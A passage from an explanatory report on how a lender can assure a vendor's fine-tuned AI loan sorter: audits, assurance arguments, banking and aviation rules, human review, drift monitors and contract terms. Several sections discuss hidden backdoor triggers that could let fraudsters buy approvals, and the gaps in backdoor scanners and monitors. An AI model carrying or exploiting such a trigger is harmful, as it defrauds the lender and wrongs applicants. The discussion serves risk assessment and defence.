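Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that suitable auditors are available. An auditor needs a deep understanding of training and enough security to protect another company's trade secrets, and in many cases there may be nobody both sides trust. Waiwitlikhit's team developed ZKAudit partly for this reason. Brundage and colleagues also worry about capacity, because the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. They suggest that organisations with different skills work together. The shortage is probably worse for audits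 of frontier developers than for audits of the vendor, since many people can judge whether a file of loan records is sound.

More assurance costs more, and automation will remove only some of that cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite an average of $13 million for a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. A vendor that sells loan sorters couldn't pay even a small fraction of that for each release. But it could have an auditor examine the loan records once and check later releases more briefly, as long as the records stayed the same.

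An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each report to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For the lender, the most important condition is that the sorter's hash stays the same. An audit of release 2.4 isn't evidence about release 2.5, even if the vendor keeps the report on its website.

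Audits also need clear standards. Without them, an auditor can report only that a company followed its own rules, however weak those are. Brundage and colleagues worry that this could turn auditing into box-ticking.

### The White House Accord's auditors

Some of the largest developers have promised to bring in outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, in September 2026, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying them out. Each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same day, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls,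 including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The deadline applies only to hiring an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The announced terms also don't specify how much the auditors will see, so nobody can yet place these audits on the scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Six companies are looking for auditors in the same month, so the shortage of qualified people may limit the first audits.

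Buyers may never see the findings. The announced commitments provide for only the companies' own board committees to read them, and neither report mentions a duty to publish the results or show them to customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies publish a summary or edited version and give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A large customer might get such a summary by asking for it in a contract. A mid-sized lender that has no contract with the developer would have to hope that the developer publishes one.

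A published report might not help the lender much anyway. The auditors' task is to monitor safety, and a model can be safe in that sense even if its developer filtered out most Polish text or trained it on the loan records that the vendor later used to test it. The report would cover version 3.1 only if one of the six companies had developed it, and none of the six is Chinese, although many Western products are built on Chinese open-weight models. The vendor hasn't signed the Accord either, so the lender will have to negotiate its own audit if it wants somebody to examine the loan records.

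## Deciding whether and how to use the model

Suppose the lender has now run every check it can afford. It has paid for a copy of release 2.4, confirmed the hash, compared the weights with version 3.1, tested the sorter on 3,000 old applications, scanned it for backdoors and paid an auditor to read the vendor's loan records. The evidence is strong on some points, weak on others and missing on a few, and the lender still has to decide what the sorter may do.

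### Setting out the argument

Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have faced similar decisions for decades. They write an assurance argument (usually called a safety case in those fields), a structured case that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks the overall conclusion into smaller claims, each with four parts:

1. The claim itself, worded so that it could turn out to be false.
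2. The evidence for it.
3. The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.
4. The doubt that remains.

The claim "The sorter makes a serious error on fewer than 0.1 per cent of applications like last year's" is precise enough to be useful, while "The sorter is accurate" is too vague. The evidence is 3,000 tests without a serious failure. The reasoning is the zero-failure bound, which assumes that the tests were independent. The claim may not hold for applicants unlike last year's, or for anyone who knows a secret trigger. People tend to leave out the reasoning because it seems obvious, but it contains most of the assumptions.

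Some researchers put numbers on the remaining doubt. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Here r and s are the amounts of evidence for and against a claim, and W is a constant that keeps some uncertainty however much evidence there is. With W set to 2, an auditor who checks 18 loan files and finds them all sound has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If nine are sound and nine faulty, belief and disbelief are both 0.45. If the auditor opens none, uncertainty is 1. A probability of 50 per cent could describe both the half-faulty batch and the unopened one, but the lender should reject the first and have somebody read the second.

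PaTAS passes such opinions through a neural network alongside the normal calculations. It can flag a correct answer that depends on weights learned from corrupted data. Because it calculates trust in the weights during training, the vendor could use it but the lender couldn't.

An assurance argument can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The best protection is to have someone look for faults in the argument, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "effective challenge". The challengers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report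 them and enough standing to get something changed. At the lender, the manager who chose the vendor would not be independent enough.

### AMLAS and the missing records

A well-known method for building such an argument about machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

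1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the model's role in keeping it safe.
2. Turn the safety needs into requirements for the model, such as a maximum error rate.
3. Set requirements for the data, collect it, and justify it as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model, and record the main choices and the reasons for them.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers haven't used.
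6. Put the model into the system, and check that the system can cope with the model's errors.

The method assumes that whoever writes the argument works with the people who train the model, so they can collect more data or retrain after a failure at stage 5. The lender can carry out stages 1, 2, 5 and 6 itself. For stage 3, it has the auditor's report on the loan records but nothing comparable for the web pages the developer used for training. For stage 4, it has whatever the vendor logged during fine-tuning, and only what the developer chose to publish about the original training.

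The lender could leave those gaps unfilled and rely more heavily on its own tests, but the results are weaker evidence when it doesn't know what data the model was trained on. For example, good results on ten applicants with several short-term jobs would give the lender more reason to expect good results on similar applicants if it knew that the training data included thousands of such people.

### How regulated fields treat parts of unknown origin

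Other industries have long bought components whose history they can't see. Their rules are a useful guide, although none fits a pretrained model well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that governments have made progress on guidance for machine learning, but that it can't adequately address the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

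Makers of medical devices follow IEC 62304, a 2006 standard for developing and maintaining software, last amended by IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). The standard uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, and for older software without adequate records of its development. A manufacturer may use SOUP but must identify the exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify what the component has to do and how well, state what hardware and software it needs, and check any published list of its known bugs.

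These duties suit a database better than a pretrained model. Nobody can fully specify what a language model should do, and developers don't publish numbered lists of a model's wrong answers. Even if they did, the next version might correct some of those errors and introduce new ones. A manufacturer that fine-tunes the model also makes the purchased component partly its own work.

A second edition is in preparation, but it probably won't solve these problems. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, excludes the quality of AI training data and the validation of emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that nobody specified. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex with no new mandatory requirements, and that publication may slip to 2029. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that an earlier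 attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022. Manufacturers can use a newer IEC document on data, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026). Their data suppliers can follow it too, so a manufacturer could make this a condition of purchase.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models. They accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they apply the same principles to its model as to one a bank built itself. The bank should understand the model's design and development data, have somebody validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank can make that comparison without the vendor's help, but the guidance offers no real substitute for understanding development data that the vendor withholds.

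The guidance also excludes generative AI. The sorter began as a generative model but now mainly chooses among three answers, so a bank could argue either way about whether the guidance covers it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models (OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

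On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative AI and agents, and covers credit decisions. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) Its main principle is that controls may need to be stricter where a failure would do more harm. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists provenance among the factors a bank could weigh, and notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received their own set of questions, documents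 and risk tiers in September.

Aviation regulators want to know much more about a model's history. Engineers who write conventional flight software link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance", which focuses on the data and training. Under its March 2024 concept paper, a company defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data covers them, keeps training and test data separate, documents the training, and provides evidence that the model will work on new inputs. EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness for comment in November 2025.

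A pretrained model like version 3.1 would have great difficulty meeting these requirements. A company that downloaded it could define the operating conditions and run the tests, but it couldn't show that the undisclosed training data covers those conditions. Carmakers have a related problem. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed found that their safety standards gave no suitable guidance on machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, helps engineers set acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

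The medical and banking rules let a buyer compensate for a component's missing development history by controlling how it uses the component. EASA's proposals leave less room for this, presumably because nobody may have time to intervene when a system fails in flight. A lender has more options because it can usually delay a loan decision by a day.

### The lender's evidence in one table

The overall claim is that release 2.4 is acceptable for sorting this lender's applications. It depends on seven smaller claims:

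| Claim | Best available evidence | What it shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender is running release 2.4 | Hash of its own copy | The file is the one named in the contract | How the vendor made it |
| Release 2.4 came from version 3.1 | Comparison of weights; the vendor's records | The two models are closely related | What data the developer used for version 3.1 |
| The vendor used sound loan records | An auditor's reading of the files; 60 repeated stretches of training | The vendor didn't depart widely from its record | Whether one stretch was false; errors that look normal |
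| It sorts ordinary applications well | 3,000 old applications that the vendor never saw | 93 per cent correct; serious failures probably below 0.1 per cent | Whether people the lender once refused would have repaid |
| It works for smaller groups | Separate results for each group | For 150 self-employed applicants, serious failures probably below 2 per cent | Results for groups with few or no past applicants |
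| Nobody can buy an approval | A backdoor scan; comparison with version 3.1 | No sign of the triggers these methods can find | Other triggers; a backdoor already in version 3.1 |
| The lender can explain a refusal | Tests that change one detail at a time | Which details would change the decision | Why the model relies on those details |

The claim about bought approvals has the weakest support, and more scanning would add little because detectors miss whole classes of backdoor. The lender can't estimate the chance of a backdoor with any confidence. It can, however, calculate how high that chance would have to be to make the sorter a bad bargain:

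break-even probability = yearly saving / loss if somebody exploits a backdoor

Suppose the sorter saves €100,000 a year, and a gang with a working trigger could take out 100 loans of €20,000 and repay none of them. The loss would be €2 million, so the break-even probability is 5 per cent a year. Now suppose the lender lets the sorter approve only loans of up to €5,000, and its checks stop the gang after 30 loans. The loss falls to €150,000. Even if the saving falls to €60,000, the break-even probability rises to 40 per cent. The lender could reasonably believe that the real chance of such a fraud is below 40 per cent a year, though it would struggle to prove that it is below 5 per cent.

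The lender could get such a check by having staff read a random 5 per cent of automatic approvals. They would then have a 79 per cent chance of reading at least one of the gang's first 30 applications, but they would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

This calculation counts only the lender's own money. It leaves out a woman who loses a house because the sorter wrongly refused her.

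### From drafting letters to refusing loans

Suppose the lender uses the model only to draft letters, after a member of staff has decided on the loan. Staff read each draft and can correct it before sending it. A hidden trigger might produce a strange letter, but it couldn't affect the loan decision. Most of the unknowns in the table hardly matter for this use. The lender could start after a short trial, as long as staff check the reasons and figures in each letter against the file.

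Automatic refusals are far riskier, partly because the lender would rarely discover the wrongful ones. It finds out about a bad approval when the borrower stops paying, but somebody who is wrongly refused borrows elsewhere or goes without, so the lender doesn't learn that she would have repaid. A few people may complain, but years of use wouldn't reveal the true error rate. Automatic refusals also make the gaps in the evidence on small groups, loan records and explanations serious. On the evidence in the table, the lender shouldn't let the sorter refuse anybody on its own.

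Adding a human reviewer helps only if that person makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. According to Morrison Foerster, bank examiners draw a related distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone acts on it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The lender needs someone in the loop when it refuses credit.

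The lender can measure how much human review contributes by marking 50 sound applications "refuse" and mixing them with the real ones. If staff overturn 30 of these, the review catches roughly 60 per cent of wrongful refusals. If they overturn only five, they are mostly copying the model, and the lender should have them decide before they see its answer.

### The options and their costs

If the lender receives 30,000 applications a year and the sorter recommends refusing 9,000, reviewing each recommended refusal for ten minutes would take staff 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job.

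| Option | Main cost | Effect on the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sorter as it is | Almost nothing at first | Leaves them all in place |
| Restrict the use | Part of the saving | Limits the loss, whatever causes it |
| Keep human review | About 1,500 hours a year for refusals | Catches errors that staff can recognise |
| Demand more disclosure | Negotiation, audit fees, perhaps a higher price | Reduces doubts about the loan records more than about version 3.1 |
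| Choose a model with published data | New fine-tuning and tests, perhaps lower accuracy | Lets outsiders inspect the original data |
| Train its own model | Modest for a scoring formula, millions for a language model | Removes the supplier but not the lender's own mistakes |
| Decline | The whole saving | Removes the sorter's risks but keeps those of staff decisions |

Disclosure may take less effort if buyers can share the work. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, for an independent body that would help certify banks' vendors. A certificate could save each small lender from asking the same questions, but its reliability would depend on the evidence behind it.

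A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Examples include the Swiss model Apertus and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. If the vendor built the sorter on one of these, the lender could have somebody search the original data, and much of the missing material for stages 3 and 4 of AMLAS would be available.

A reader could still miss problems in published data, and the vendor's loan records would still be private. Neumann and Singh add that the software around an open model can remain a black box. Fully open models have also tended to be less capable than the best open-weight models, but the difference may be small for sorting loans. The vendor could fine-tune both kinds on the same records, and the lender could test both on its 3,000 applications. If the fully open version scored 92 per cent instead of 93, it would make about 300 more mistakes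 a year, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

The lender could realistically train its own model if it settled for a simple scoring formula. The formula couldn't read letters, but the lender would know where every record used to build it came from.

The lender could reasonably let release 2.4 approve loans of up to €5,000 when the lender's own formula also approves them, and send every other application to staff. Staff would treat a "refuse" from the sorter only as a reason to read the application. The lender could also use the model to draft letters and, before the contract comes up for renewal, ask the vendor to quote for a version built on a fully open model.

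### Noticing unfamiliar applications

The lender tested the sorter on past applicants, so it needs to notice when new applicants differ from them. A monitor can check each application and send unfamiliar ones to staff. But one engineer who spoke to Heyn and colleagues warned against relying on the monitor alone, because safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, developed a monitor that works on a finished model:

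1. It takes a random sample of the training data and records the model's embedding of each example, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
2. It measures how far a new input's embedding is from those in the sample, and how much its direction differs from theirs.
3. It combines the two results into a mistrust score.
4. It compares the scores of the last 25 or 50 inputs with those of the sample, to detect a gradual change.

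The distance measure takes account of details that normally rise and fall together. For two details x and y, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ between them, it is

D = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both gets a D of about 4.4. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations below average and who wants a loan two above gets a D of 40, because the combination is extreme even though neither value is extreme alone.

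The monitor's AUC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones was 0.74 on speech and 0.77 on recordings of brain activity, and the paper gives both 0.81 and 0.84 for images. The brain recordings are the closest to the lender's situation. The model was trained to detect seizures in patients aged 20 to 60 at one hospital, and the unfamiliar inputs were recordings from children and from other hospitals. The older methods tested, such as relying on the model's own confidence, scored about 0.1 lower.

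If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.77 that flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs will catch only about 28 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Suppose 1,500 of the lender's 30,000 applications are unfamiliar. The monitor would correctly flag just over 400 and wrongly flag about 1,400. Staff could read these 1,800 extra applications, but the monitor would miss almost 1,100 unfamiliar ones. Detecting a change in the whole stream is easier. In the trials, the error was below 20 per cent for more than 90 per cent of streams.

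The method needs a sample of the training data, which the lender doesn't have. It could use its 3,000 test applications instead. The monitor would look for applicants unlike those the lender has tested, whether or not the vendor's records included similar people. This may suit the lender better, because its limit on serious failures comes from its own tests. But the published results are for monitors with real training data, so the lender should measure how well its own version works. For instance, it could remove all the self-employed applicants from the sample and count how many of them the monitor flags.

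If the sorter were hosted, the lender couldn't see its embeddings but could still apply the distance formula to income, loan size and other details on the form. Neither version of the check would be likely to detect a secret ten-digit reference number in an otherwise ordinary application.

### Contract terms on changes and liability

The lender's evidence is about release 2.4, so the contract has to control what happens when the vendor wants to replace it. A bare promise to give notice of "material changes" would let the vendor decide what is material. The lender could ask for these terms instead:

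- A change means any alteration to the weights, base model, hidden instructions, filters or numerical precision.
- The vendor gives 60 days' notice and supplies the new release for testing during that time.
- The lender may keep the old release for six months, and may leave without penalty if the new one fails its tests.
- The vendor reports any security incident or serious flaw within 48 hours of learning of it, including a flaw in version 3.1.

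The periods are negotiable, but the lender needs enough time to repeat its tests. It should also test each new release on applications the vendor hasn't seen, because a vendor that has seen the old test set could tune the sorter to it.

US regulators have proposed giving banks less detailed advice about such terms. The current *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) lists factors to consider in contract negotiations. The replacement they proposed in September 2026 omits those lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It would also let a bank accept a vendor that can't share some information if other factors make up for it. Comments closed on 16 November, and the 2023 guidance remains in effect until the agencies finish the new one.

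Under the proposal, a bank would stay liable for what its vendors do in regulated activities. Barilone (2026), in *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You*, makes the same point about companies that collect mortgage payments. A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the lender, but it can't transfer the lender's legal duties.

Reimbursement may also be small. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a lender that pays €80,000 a year and loses €2 million to a backdoor would recover at most 4 per cent of its loss. The lender should ask for a higher limit for cases where the vendor gave a false answer, made an undisclosed change or concealed a known flaw. It should also ask for proof of insurance, since a small vendor may have no other way to pay.

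The general law is unlikely to fill the gap. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they compensate people for injury, property damage and loss of data. Purely financial loss and discrimination aren't enough for a claim, so the rules would help neither the lender nor an applicant the sorter wrongly turned down.

The contract should therefore also help the lender correct the effects of faults on applicants. It should require the vendor to keep old releases and help rerun past cases when somebody finds a fault. The lender needs to keep each application and record which release processed it, the sorter's answer and the final decision. The lender can then identify the applicants for whom the sorter's answer would have been different without the fault, and reopen their applications.
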